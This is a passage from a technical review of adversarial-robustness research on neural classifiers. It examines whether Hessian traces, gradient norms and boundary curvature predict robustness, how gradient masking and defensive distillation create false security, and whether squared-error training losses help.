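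The top eigenvalue of the weight Hessian, by contrast, orders 25 of the 28 pairs correctly. It rose from 33 to 3,769 as the batch size grew. The researchers warn that the weight Hessian has no general connection with robustness to input changes, and the rescaling experiment of Stutz and colleagues confirms this. Batch size probably affected both the weight eigenvalue and the accuracy.

The gradient norm may have failed to track robustness because the study didn't divide the margin by it, so differences in logit scale remain. The ranking of the eight networks might also have been different under a stronger attack. The researchers say that ten steps made no difference, but on another of their CIFAR-10 networks accuracy was 15.3% after one step and 4.5% after ten.

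Jung, Lukasik and Keuper (2023) attacked far more networks in *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness*. They tested all 6,466 distinct architectures in NAS-Bench-201, a collection of small image classifiers that differ in how their layers connect. Each network had the same 200 epochs of ordinary training. The attacks were the single-step attack, 40-step PGD, Square Attack and AutoAttack's adaptive PGD, with budgets from 0.1/255 to at least 8/255.

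For each trained network, the Frobenius norm of the logits' Jacobian and the top eigenvalue of a Hessian were averaged over ten batches of 256 images. Each measure was then compared with robust accuracy using Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The correlation is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when the two shares are equal.

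On CIFAR-10, the Jacobian norm ranked the architectures' robustness well against the single-step attack and against the other attacks at small budgets. The correlation weakened as the budget grew, most clearly for adaptive PGD. The Hessian eigenvalue behaved similarly. Jung and colleagues conclude that the measures are a good first approach but should be used with caution at larger perturbations.

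This pattern arises partly because the derivatives are local, but two other effects probably contribute. At a budget of 0.1/255, few images change class, so ranking networks by robust accuracy is almost the same as ranking them by clean accuracy. At large budgets, strong attacks reduce the accuracy of most ordinary networks to nearly zero, and the remaining differences are mostly noise. The budgets in between are the most informative.

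Zhang and colleagues compared four CIFAR-10 architectures, apparently all trained against the CW attack. Their measure is the top eigenvalue of the Fisher information matrix F, averaged over images:

| Architecture | Mean top eigenvalue of F | Mean of its reciprocal | CW success | PGD success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,686 | 14.3% | 56.0% |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 77.4 | 39.4% | 97.0% |
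| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.6 | 23.0% | 89.2% |
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.2 | 54.6% | 94.8% |

The mean eigenvalue orders five of the six pairs of networks correctly for CW and four for PGD. The mean reciprocal orders all six correctly for CW. A random ranking of four networks would get all six pairs right one time in 24, and the researchers had four chances of a perfect result because they tried two versions of the measure against two attacks. They set the PGD results aside because the networks had trained against a different attack, but an attack that differs from the one used in training is the better test.

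A single image can also dominate the mean reciprocal. Among 500 images, one with an eigenvalue of 2 × 10⁻⁸ adds 100,000 to the mean, more than VGG16's entire score. The eigenvalue is this small when the network is extremely confident, whether or not a decision boundary is nearby.

The measures can't be used to compare robustness across datasets. For ResNet18, the mean eigenvalue was 5.95 on medical images and 1.11 on ImageNet, but the CW attack succeeded on 37% of the medical images and 95% of the ImageNet ones.

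### Curvature of the boundary

Sun measured the curvature of the decision boundary instead of the loss. The method uses only predicted classes, so the measurements don't depend on the loss function or the scale of the logits. As an attack moved along the boundary, Sun fitted a circle through neighbouring points in a two-dimensional slice. The curvature is the inverse of the circle's radius, with the radius measured in units of the attack's current distance from the image.

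Ordinary networks again had much more curved boundaries than adversarially trained ones. At the smallest distances Sun compared, the average logarithm of the curvature was 3.24 for an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-50 and between 0.17 and 0.80 for three adversarially trained ones. Sun concludes that curvature also tracks the exact degree of robustness among robust networks.

The figures support this only weakly. Sun's ten adversarially trained networks form three sets: three trained on CIFAR-10 against attacks bounded in Euclidean norm, four trained on CIFAR-10 against attacks bounded in max norm, and three trained on ImageNet. At the smallest distances, the more robust network has the flatter boundary in eight of the 12 pairs within these sets. That rises to 18 of 22 if we add the ordinary network to each set, but all ten added pairs compare an ordinary network with a robust one.

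Curvature also doesn't measure how far away the boundary is. In the ordinary networks, Sun's attack reached a flatter boundary when any wrong class counted as success than when it had to produce one chosen class. Yet most attacks succeed faster when any wrong class counts. Sun therefore warns against treating curvature as an indicator of attack success.

### Clean accuracy as a rival explanation

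Among Sun's adversarially trained networks, clean accuracy predicts robust accuracy better than curvature does, and it orders all 12 pairs correctly. This table gives the same comparison for the other studies that report enough numbers. A pair is ordered correctly if the network with the smaller value of the measure, or the higher clean accuracy, is more robust.

| Study and networks | Measure | Attack | Correct by measure | Correct by clean accuracy |
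|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hessian-based Analysis of Large Batch Training and Robustness to Adversaries*, eight ordinary | ‖g‖ | single-step | 7 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
| The same eight | top eigenvalue of H | single-step | 13 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
| Zhang and colleagues, four architectures | top eigenvalue of F | PGD | 4 of 6 | not reported |
| Sun, ten adversarially trained | boundary curvature | AutoAttack | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
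| Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues, three adversarially trained | ‖g‖₁ | AutoAttack | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

In the last row, robust accuracy correlates almost perfectly with both the gradient norm and clean accuracy, so three networks aren't enough to tell which one matters. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, because an image that the network misclassifies without an attack can't count as robust. Better architectures, more data and longer training can raise both.

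Pooling ordinary and robust networks hides this confounder. Ordinary networks usually have higher clean accuracy than robust ones but no robust accuracy, so clean accuracy looks like a poor predictor of robustness. With the ordinary networks included, clean accuracy orders only 13 of Sun's 22 pairs correctly.

A network that misclassifies more unaltered images also tends to have a larger mean gradient norm, even if its correct predictions are equally robust, because the cross-entropy loss has large gradients when the network is confident and wrong.

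For an adversarially trained Swin-B, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues report a mean gradient norm of 10.96 on images where ten-step PGD failed and 75.90 on images where it succeeded. This gap is weaker evidence than it looks that the gradient norm tracks the robustness of individual images, because the second group, 40.75% of the test set, includes the 23.14% of the test set that the network misclassified without any attack. These images make up more than half of the group, and the researchers found that such images mostly have high gradient norms.

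The remedy is to average the measure over correctly classified images and compare it with the share of those images that the network still classifies correctly under attack. For the three ImageNet networks, these shares are 55%, 73% and 76%, in the same order as before. Errors on unattacked images therefore don't explain the whole difference in robust accuracy, but testing the measure still requires the gradient norms on correctly classified images.

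### Attacks that rely on the same gradient

The single-step attack and the gradient norm both depend on the gradient at the unaltered image. If that gradient poorly predicts the loss further from the image, both can make a network look robust when it isn't. Some of the agreement between them therefore comes from this shared dependence, and Jung and colleagues found the strongest correlations for this attack.

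Their search for robust architectures shows that a ranking under a weak attack can be a poor guide to robustness under a stronger one. When they selected architectures by accuracy under the single-step attack at 1/255, local search found networks that averaged 69.10% under that attack, close to the best possible 69.24%. Under adaptive PGD at the same budget, these networks averaged only 23.18%, while the best architecture in the collection reached 54.02%.

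A strong attack can also separate networks that the derivatives can't. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues compared two Swin-B networks, one adversarially trained and one trained with a gradient-norm penalty:

| Measure | Gradient-norm penalty | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 | 51.58% | 56.12% |
| Mean ‖g‖₂ | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Mean largest absolute eigenvalue of H | 0.79 | 0.75 |
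| Mean normalised curvature | 2.15 | 2.17 |
| Local linearity error | 0.0000186 | 0.0000082 |

The differences between the networks' derivatives are within sampling error. For the eigenvalue, the difference is 0.04 and the standard errors are about 0.06 and 0.03. The networks still differ by 4.5 points under AutoAttack.

The local linearity error in the last row distinguishes the two networks because it depends on the loss away from the image itself. The researchers draw two random perturbations within the budget, pick a random point on the line between them and compare the loss there with a straight-line interpolation between the losses at the two ends. They average the squared difference over many draws. The adversarially trained network's error is less than half the penalised network's. On a separate set of 1,000 images, the two networks had similar gradient norms at the start of a PGD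 attack, but the penalised network's norm grew faster as the attack proceeded.

The comparison involves only two networks, so it can't show that the linearity error is a better predictor in general. It does show that networks with nearly identical average gradients and curvatures can differ in robustness, even when their clean accuracies are within a point of each other.

### Evidence for the trace itself

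None of these studies compared tr H with robust accuracy. They used the top eigenvalue, the L1 norm of a margin's Hessian, the curvature of the decision boundary or the consistency of the gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues came closest by reporting eigenvalue spectra, but they used them to compare training stages rather than to rank networks.

The most relevant large-scale evidence comes from Jung and colleagues, who measured the Jacobian norm of the NAS-Bench-201 networks. These networks are piecewise linear in evaluation mode, so the square of this norm is the Hessian trace for the squared loss. The results suggest that this trace is good at ranking ordinary networks by robustness when the attack budget is small, and less good when it is large. The cross-entropy trace could rank them differently because it also depends on the predicted probabilities.

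Their Hessian results are less useful here because it is unclear which Hessian they measured. They describe the eigenvalue as belonging to the input Hessian, but they computed it with a tool designed for the loss surface during training, which usually means the weight Hessian.

Results for the top eigenvalue don't carry over to the trace, because the trace can be up to nine times the top eigenvalue in a ten-class ReLU network with cross-entropy. In the batch-size experiment, the largest mean top eigenvalue was only 2.4 times the smallest, so ranking the eight networks by trace could have given any order.

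A direct test would need a few dozen networks with similar clean accuracy and the same type of training. For each network, it would compare the Hessian trace on correctly classified images with minimum-norm distances and AutoAttack results on the same images.

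## When a small gradient or trace hides a vulnerable classifier

A small gradient norm and a small trace mean that the loss hardly changes close to the input, but the decision boundary can still be nearby. If the classifier is extremely confident, the loss can stay flat almost up to the boundary. A rounding step can make the gradient zero, and the loss can also become steep just beyond the measured point.

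### How confidence shrinks both readings

Multiplying all the logits by the same positive number changes the softmax probabilities but not the predicted class. If we multiply the logits of the logistic example by 10, the score rises from 1 to 10 and the length of w from 5 to 50. The probability of the wrong class falls from 0.269 to 0.0000454. The gradient norm is then 50 × 0.0000454 = 0.0023 and the trace is 2,500 × 0.0000454 = 0.11, but the input is still 0.20 from the decision boundary.

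| Logits multiplied by | ‖g‖₂ | tr H | Distance from loss gradient | Distance from loss gradient and curvature | Margin / norm of its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.24 | 0.062 | 0.205 | 0.200 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1.34 | 4.92 | 0.283 | 0.205 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.71 | 10.2 | 0.906 | 0.293 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.11 | 305 | 3.5 | 0.20 |

The two loss-based estimates are of how far the input has to move before the loss reaches log 2. With a factor of 10, the loss starts near zero with almost no slope and climbs only near the boundary. The estimate from the gradient alone is then about 1,500 times too large, and the estimate that includes the curvature is still 17 times too large. The factor cancels in the last column, which stays at 0.20.

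Small readings don't always mislead. Dividing the logits by 10 also shrinks the gradient norm and the trace, but both distance estimates become accurate because the loss is then nearly linear in the score. As the factor multiplying the logits grows, the trace rises to a peak of 11.0 at a factor of 2.4 and then falls.

On misclassified images, higher confidence makes the gradient larger. If the true label of the logistic point were −1, multiplying the logits by 10 would raise its gradient norm from 3.66 to 50. In a test set with one such misclassified point for every 19 correctly classified copies, the same scaling would lower the median norm from 1.34 to 0.0023 but raise the mean from 1.46 to 2.50. A mean far above the median, together with probabilities close to 1, suggests that confidence is causing the small readings.

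### Relative sharpness and confident errors

Walter and colleagues used this kind of scaling to study whether flatness protects a network from attacks. Their measure, relative sharpness, comes from the weight Hessian of the last layer and not from the input Hessian. Let φ be the vector of features that enters the last layer, w that layer's weight matrix and H_w the Hessian of the loss with respect to w. Relative sharpness is

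κ = ‖w‖² tr H_w,

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For cross-entropy on a single image, they derive

κ = ‖w‖² ‖φ‖² Σ_k p_k(1 − p_k).

The factor ‖w‖² comes from Petzka and colleagues, who wanted a flatness measure that stays the same when layers are rescaled. Doubling w and halving φ leaves the network's output and κ unchanged. Scaling w alone changes the logits and therefore κ.

Relative sharpness, κ, can be zero at a point where the input trace is not. The logistic point is at x = (0, 0), so its feature vector has length zero. If we leave out the bias, κ is therefore zero, while the input trace is 4.92.

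Walter and colleagues connect κ to input changes through a bound on the rise in loss. Suppose the feature extractor has Lipschitz constant Λ, the feature vector at x has length at least r, and inputs have length at most 1. For K classes and m features, an input change of length δ raises the loss by at most

(δ²/2r²) Λ²κ + (δ³/24r³) KmΛ⁶.

The first step of the proof is to write the change in the features as ΔAφ, where A is an orthogonal matrix and Δ is at most Λδ/r. Changing the features this way has the same effect as changing the weights by ΔwA, by the identity of Petzka and colleagues from the first section. A Taylor expansion in the weights then gives one term with κ and one with the third derivatives.

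The expansion also has a first-order term, which the derivation drops by assuming that the weights are at a minimum. But no finite weights minimise the cross-entropy of a single image, because greater confidence in the correct class always lowers it. Even when the weights minimise the loss over a whole dataset, the gradient for a single image can be nonzero. Opazo's example in the first section shows that the loss can then rise far more than the formula allows, so the bound must include the gradient term to be valid.

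Even without this problem, flatness would guarantee a small rise in loss only within a limited radius. As κ approaches zero, the guaranteed radius for a rise of at most ε approaches (r/Λ)(24ε/(KmΛ³))^(1/3). For ten classes, 512 features, r = 1 and ε = log 2, this limit is 0.15 if Λ = 1 and 0.0015 if Λ = 10. Walter and colleagues say they don't intend the bound as a tight practical guarantee.

To vary κ without retraining, they multiplied the last layer's weights by factors from 0.25 to 50. They tested four architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 as the main case. They used a deliberately weak 25-step PGD attack that moved each image by at most 0.025 in the Euclidean norm. The original network's accuracy under this attack was 90.33%. They then computed each scaled network's loss along the same attack paths. In the example they plot, the loss rose steadily with a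 factor of 0.5, but with a factor of 50 it stayed almost constant at first, then rose suddenly.

The logistic example behaves the same way. With a factor of 50, the loss is about 10⁻¹¹ at a distance of 0.10, 0.69 at the boundary and 12.5 at a distance of 0.25. A larger factor keeps the loss flat until closer to the boundary but doesn't move the boundary, so the scaled network is exactly as easy to fool as the original.

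Within one network, images with lower sharpness tended to have wider flat regions, though the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. Comparing sharpness across networks is riskier. The flat regions in an adversarially trained ResNet-18 were so much wider than in an ordinary one that the researchers used an attack radius 20 times as large. Yet they describe the two networks' Hessian traces as similar, apparently about 0.6 for the ordinary network and 1.0 for the adversarially trained one. They attribute the similarity to the adversarially trained network's lower confidence.

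Walter and colleagues also followed κ along a stronger attack, ten steps of PGD with a budget of 8/255. It peaked near the decision boundary and then fell almost to zero at the adversarial example, while the loss kept rising before levelling off. They call the flat region of confident errors the "Uncanny Valley". The input trace of the logistic example also rises and then falls, from 4.92 at the start to 6.25 at the boundary and 0.44 at a distance of 1, where the wrong class has a probability of 0.98. The gradient norm there is 4.91, close to its maximum. Walter and colleagues write that gradients nearly vanish in such regions, which is true only if the loss uses the predicted label instead of the true one.

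The paper concludes that flatness protects a network only locally, and that trace-based measures don't separate the stability of the learned features from the confidence of the last layer. Its argument that a flat last layer makes all earlier layers flat doesn't cover transformers, because attention can add its own curvature. In three language models under a prompt attack, the sharpness measured at individual prompts rose and then fell, but the plotted values stayed in the thousands.

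### Gradient masking, from distillation to obfuscated gradients

In another experiment, Walter and colleagues raised the factor to 100. Accuracy under PGD at 8/255 rose from 0% to 93%, the same as on unaltered images. But the adversarial examples they had found with a factor of 1 fooled the scaled networks every time. This is called gradient masking, where the attack fails because the gradient is useless for finding the adversarial examples that exist nearby.

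Rounding is a more likely cause of the failure than the lack of curvature they cite, because a loss with a clear slope and no curvature is the easiest kind to attack. PGD in the max norm uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a tiny gradient works as well as a large one until the computer rounds it to zero. In 32-bit arithmetic, p_y − 1 becomes exactly zero once the logit margin exceeds about 17. The other probabilities also become zero at a margin of about 104, or about 87 on hardware that discards the very smallest numbers.

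Defensive distillation is an early defence with this weakness. One network learns the ordinary labels with its logits divided by a temperature T before the softmax. A second network learns to reproduce the first one's probabilities at the same temperature, but classifies new images with T = 1. Because training divides its logits by T, the second network learns logits about T times as large as it otherwise would. Papernot and McDaniel (2016), in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation*, reported that the method also stopped the fast gradient sign attack, in addition to the iterative attack on which its inventors had first tested it.

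In the same month, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measured the effect on a network for handwritten digits. With T = 100, the mean L1 norm of the logits rose from 5.8 to 482, and the iterative attack succeeded on only 0.45% of images. That attack used logit derivatives and gave every logit equal weight, however little it affected the probabilities. Carlini and Wagner switched to the gradient of the softmax output and divided the logits by T to keep this gradient from vanishing. The success rate rose to 96.4%, compared with 86% for the same attack on an ordinary network. A month later, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) introduced three attacks that always succeeded, with or without distillation.

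Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from one machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. Their attacks reduced the accuracy of six of these to between 0% and 9%, and that of the seventh to 55%. Adversarial training, which didn't mask its gradients, kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

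They use the term obfuscated gradients for masking that follows from a defence's design, and they distinguish three causes, each of which distorts a reading in its own way:

- Shattered gradients come from operations without a useful derivative, such as rounding, and often give a norm of zero. An attacker can run the operation as usual but replace its derivative with that of a smooth approximation during the backward pass.
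- Stochastic gradients come from random changes to the input or the network, so one backward pass measures a single random draw. Averaging the gradient over many draws solves this.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients come from very long chains of computation. The norm can be close to zero or enormous, and neither value is informative.

Sampling the gradient at more points around an image can still miss a vulnerability. The CLEVER score from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox uses random samples to estimate the largest gradient norm in a ball around the image. In *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, Goodfellow (2018) put a staircase function in front of a network to round each pixel value. The gradient is then zero at almost every point, so CLEVER gives the network an extremely high robustness score. Replacing the jumps with very short ramps makes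 the function continuous, as CLEVER's theory requires, but random samples will still almost always miss the ramps.

In *On Extensions of CLEVER*, Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018) replied that CLEVER uses logits, which avoids a saturated softmax, and that an analyst who knows about the staircase can skip it in the backward pass. On an ImageNet network, their average score for the runner-up class was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with pixel values reduced to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression. These scores don't suggest that preprocessing added robustness. The reply works for known preprocessing, but it doesn't answer Goodfellow's other objection, that CLEVER gives no warning when a numerical problem has removed the gradient.

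### Masking without an intentional defence

Training alone can also produce overconfidence and masking. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-mark classifiers that often gave one of the two classes a probability of exactly 1. Two architectures returned zero gradients during attacks, which the paper attributes to the limits of floating-point numbers. A modified loss based on differences between logits solved the problem.

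*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar effect in text classifiers. A film-review classifier had 20.4% accuracy under an attack that replaces words. Scaling up its logits raised this to 59.3%, and rescaling them during the attack brought it back to 20.5%. One adversarial training method normalised the gradients during training, which accidentally made networks overconfident. Their accuracy under attack fell from 61.1% to 23.1% with the same rescaling during the attack.

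Some of the benefit of a high training temperature may be real. Raina and colleagues compared two networks after correcting the confidence of both, and training with T = 200 raised accuracy from 21.4% to 31.5%. *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax for Classification* (2025) reports "enormous robustness" from high training temperatures against gradient-based attacks on image classifiers. Defensive distillation also appeared robust to such attacks, so this result needs to be checked with the same confidence correction before anyone relies on it.

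Compressing a network can also mask gradients. Quantisation rounds a network's numbers to a few levels so that it can run on small devices. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) points out that rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, and that attackers can avoid the zero gradients by computing the perturbation on the full-precision network.

A network with masked gradients can also have a large gradient norm. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, Gomes (2022) plotted the loss along the gradient direction for CIFAR-10 networks. The loss rose quickly and stayed high in an ordinary network, and rose much less in a robust one. In networks with masked gradients, it rose sharply close to the image and then fell again, so a single large step in that direction missed the adversarial examples. Gomes therefore expected a large gradient norm, not a small one, to be the symptom of this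 kind of masking.

### Zero curvature at every tested point

A ReLU network's logits bend only at kinks. A test image almost certainly doesn't lie exactly on a kink, and neither do any of a million random points around it. If the margin's Hessian is zero for all 10,000 images in a test set, we learn only that the network is piecewise linear. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues similarly warn that forcing gradients to be small can stop gradient-based attacks while leaving the network vulnerable.

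Suppose a margin starts at 1 and falls with slope −1 until a kink at t = 0.05, then with slope −20. At t = 0, the curvature is zero and the estimated distance to the boundary is 1, but the true distance is 0.05 + 0.95/20 = 0.0975. The slope and curvature are the same everywhere before the kink, so taking more measurements there doesn't help. A max-norm budget of 8/255 lets an attacker move a CIFAR-10 image by up to 1.74 in the Euclidean norm, which is far beyond such a kink.

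### A sequence of checks

Three small classifiers show which problems each check can detect. The first is the logistic example with its logits multiplied by 10. The second is the original logistic example with both inputs rounded to the nearest 1/255, which changes the distance to the boundary by less than 0.003. The third is the kinked margin with logistic loss. Every step in the table goes straight towards the boundary.

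| Measurement | Logits × 10 | Rounded inputs | Kink at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the loss gradient | 305 | infinite | 1.41 |
| The same after dividing the logits by 100 | 0.205 | infinite | 1.00 |
| Curvature from two gradients 0.001 apart | 0.12 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Curvature from two gradients 0.2 apart | 125 | 0 | 87 |
| Distance at which the class changes | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |

Rescaling the logits takes less compute than the other checks because it requires no retraining. The analyst multiplies the logits by a range of factors, repeats the measurement or attack for each, and tests any adversarial examples on the original network. Raina and colleagues choose the factor either by minimising the loss on unaltered validation data or by searching for the factor that gives the lowest accuracy under attack. Minimising the loss was enough for overconfident networks, but underconfident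 ones needed the search.

The range should include factors above 1. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) studied a method that weights training images according to their distance from the decision boundary. Multiplying the trained network's logits by 10 during PGD lowered its robust accuracy, probably because small logits give all the wrong classes similar probabilities, so the gradient points towards a mixture of them instead of the nearest one.

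Next, the analyst varies the finite-difference step from a very small value up to the size of the perturbation budget. A jump in the measured curvature, as in the first and last columns of the table, means the curvature measured at the image doesn't describe the whole budget. If inputs are rounded, the analyst has to use differences between losses instead of gradients, because the gradient is zero on every stair. In the example, a step of 0.001 gives a slope of zero, and a step of 0.02 gives 1.37, close to the slope of 1.34 without rounding.

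Testing with small steps is not enough to rule out masking. *DRIFT* (2025) compares the gradient's prediction with the actual change in loss for steps of 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001 along random directions, and takes their close agreement as evidence against masking. The logistic example with scaled logits would pass this test, because a step of 0.01 in each direction along w gives a slope of 0.00237, close to the gradient's 0.00227. Random directions also make the test weak. The median gradient norm in *DRIFT* is 1.67, so for a 224 × 224 colour image, the slope in a random direction is typically about 1.67/388 = 0.004. The reported disagreement is between 0.001 and 0.01, which is about as large as the slope if it is an absolute difference. Testing along the gradient would be more informative.

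The analyst can then find where the loss rises by recording the loss, the margin and the gradient norm at many points between the image and the edge of the budget, both along the initial gradient and along the path of a PGD attack. A late rise suggests overconfidence or a kink, and a sharp peak followed by a fall suggests the masking that Gomes found. If the gradient is zero, the analyst has to get the direction from another source, such as the same network without its rounding step.

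The last check compares attacks that use gradients with attacks that don't. An attacker who knows the gradient should do at least as well as one who doesn't, so Athalye and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when the attack without gradients does better. They list four other signs: a single-step attack beats an iterative one, random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss, a larger budget doesn't increase the success rate, or an attack with no limit on the perturbation fails on some images.

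Gomes compared several attacks at 8/255. SPSA estimates the gradient from changes in the loss at randomly perturbed inputs. Each entry is the network's accuracy:

| Network | No attack | Single-step | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-18 | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarially trained with PGD | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
| Adversarially trained with large single steps | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0% | 1.0% | 0% |
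| Feature Scatter, a published defence | 87.0% | 71.5% | 67.5% | 67.0% | 39.0% |

The network trained with large single steps is more accurate under the single-step attack than on unaltered images, which is an obvious sign of masking. A large gap between single-step and iterative attacks is weaker evidence, since the ordinary network has one too. Agreement between SPSA and PGD doesn't rule out masking. For Feature Scatter, their results agree to within half a percentage point, but AutoAttack finds far more adversarial examples.

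The same caution applies to *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026), which found that SPSA was weaker than PGD against every model except one and took this to confirm that the others don't mask their gradients. For most models, SPSA used only 16 random samples per gradient estimate. With 784 pixels, the estimate's cosine similarity to the true gradient is typically only about 0.14, so SPSA would probably have been weaker in any case. The result for the exception is more informative, because even this weak attack revealed that the model masks its gradients.

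Replacing the gradient with random noise can show whether an attack depends on it. *Keep It Real* (2025) did this for a defence that compresses images before classifying them. The attack worked about as well with noise as with the real gradient, so the gradient had given the attacker almost no information. Some defences make the correct gradient difficult to compute. *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, cites incorrect gradients in defences that clean images with a diffusion model. It concludes that no single procedure yet covers deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

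Attacks that don't use gradients can also fail because of the logits. Most of the ones Raina and colleagues used rely on predicted probabilities, which barely change when a network is overconfident. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) proposes a defence that multiplies the logits by a new random positive number at every query, so an attacker who compares scores sees changes that the perturbation didn't cause. The scaling doesn't change the predicted class, so it doesn't affect attacks that use only the class, like the one Sun used to measure boundary curvature.

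## Whether another training loss makes a classifier more robust

Changing the training loss changes the classifier's weights and can therefore move its decision boundary, while changing only the loss used for a measurement leaves the classifier as it is. Several groups have replaced or modified cross-entropy and reported much higher accuracy under attack. Stronger attacks removed most of these gains in networks trained without adversarial examples. A few smaller gains survived in networks trained with both another loss and adversarial examples.

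### Squared error under seven attacks

In *Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness*, Saito and Roy (2018) trained DenseNets, a type of convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 and on the small greyscale images of MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They compared cross-entropy with squared error on the softmax outputs. They also used squared error to train a codeword network, which outputs 128 numbers between −1 and 1. Each class has a random target vector, called its codeword, and the network predicts the class whose codeword is nearest to its output.

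The researchers ran seven attacks with full access to the weights. The gradient attacks raised the squared error instead of the cross-entropy when the network had been trained with squared error. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under six of the attacks. The first four have a max-norm budget of 0.1, about three times the usual 8/255. DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner (CW) attack have no fixed budget and search for a perturbation with a small Euclidean norm.

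| Attack | Cross-entropy | Squared error | Squared error with codewords |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Single-step | 19.3% | 66.6% | 60.4% |
| PGD | 4.1% | 60.8% | 83.9% |
| Momentum iterative | 4.1% | 50.9% | 59.3% |
| Basic iterative | 4.2% | 24.0% | 39.0% |
| DeepFool, 40 iterations | 3.1% | 6.1% | 58.2% |
| CW | 2.2% | 3.9% | 58.5% |

The basic iterative method and PGD give similar results for cross-entropy, but for squared error they differ by 36.8 points. This is unexpected, because the basic iterative method is PGD without a random starting point. Both attacks had the same perturbation budget, so PGD could have found an adversarial example for every image that the basic iterative method fooled. Therefore, at most 24.0% of the images are robust, and PGD failed on at least 36.8% of the images even though an adversarial example existed.

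The step size may explain why PGD failed. PGD took 40 steps of 0.01, and the basic iterative method took ten steps of 0.05. Squared error on softmax outputs is almost flat where the network is confident, and a large step leaves a flat region more easily than a small one. The squared-error network is still 20 points ahead under the basic iterative method, but we can't tell from ten steps of one attack how much of that lead is real robustness.

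The results for the codeword network are even less reliable. An attack without a distance limit should fool almost any network, yet the codeword network kept an accuracy of about 58% under both DeepFool and CW, regardless of the number of iterations or the constant used. CW is designed for networks whose largest output marks the predicted class, which isn't true of codeword networks. Saito and Roy adapted the attack to use distances to the codewords, and the success rate of its targeted version, which aims for a chosen wrong class, rose from 36.8% to 85.9% on CIFAR-10. The largest gain they report, 98.7 percentage points, was measured with the unadapted CW attack on the MNIST codeword network. Adapting the targeted version raised its success rate on that network from 0.6% to 71.5%.

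Saito and Roy also calculated an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant of each convolutional layer. The bounds were up to three times smaller with squared error than with cross-entropy. But smaller bounds for single layers don't show that the whole network is less sensitive. Because DenseNets use batch normalisation, halving a layer's weights would halve its bound and leave the predictions practically unchanged, as in the rescaling experiment of Stutz and colleagues.

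### Squared loss with evenly spaced targets

*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) proves that squared loss leaves a margin around the data when two classes are a positive distance apart. With high probability, the trained network classifies every possible input from the two classes correctly, and its decision boundary stays at least a distance C from all of them. The constant C is positive and doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

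The proof covers networks with one hidden ReLU layer, trained by gradient descent on inputs of length 1. It also assumes the neural tangent kernel regime, in which the network is so wide that its weights hardly move during training and it behaves like a fixed kernel method. The theorem gives no value for C and has no matching result for cross-entropy, so it doesn't show that squared loss leaves a larger margin than cross-entropy. Hu and colleagues add that the result extends to the max norm, but their inequality multiplies the distance by √d when it should divide by √d. With this corrected, the guaranteed max-norm distance for a CIFAR-10 image is C/55.

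The experiments use ordinary deep networks. Each of the K classes has a target vector of length 1, and the targets are as far apart as possible. The table gives accuracy at a max-norm budget of 2/255, averaged over five training runs.

| Dataset and network | PGD, cross-entropy | PGD, squared loss | AutoAttack, cross-entropy | AutoAttack, squared loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.8% | 30.5% | 2.7% | 4.1% |
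| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 1.0% | 37.5% | 0.3% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 2.3% | 13.8% | 1.0% | 3.7% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.8% | 6.5% | 0.4% | 2.7% |

Squared loss raises the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18's accuracy by 1.4 points under AutoAttack and by 22 points under 100-step PGD. At a perturbation size of 4/255, AutoAttack reduces the accuracy of all eight networks to 0.2% or less. Squared loss alone therefore moves the decision boundary a little at most, and most of the PGD gain comes from PGD failing to find adversarial examples that exist.

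Hu and colleagues explain why raising the squared loss is a poor attack. If the output equals the target vector v of the correct class, the loss is at its minimum, so the gradient is zero and gives no direction for the first step. Later steps may make the network more confident in the correct class, because moving the output from v to 2v raises the squared distance from 0 to 1 without changing the predicted class. With ten classes, the nearest decision boundary is only 0.745 from v, a squared distance of 0.56.

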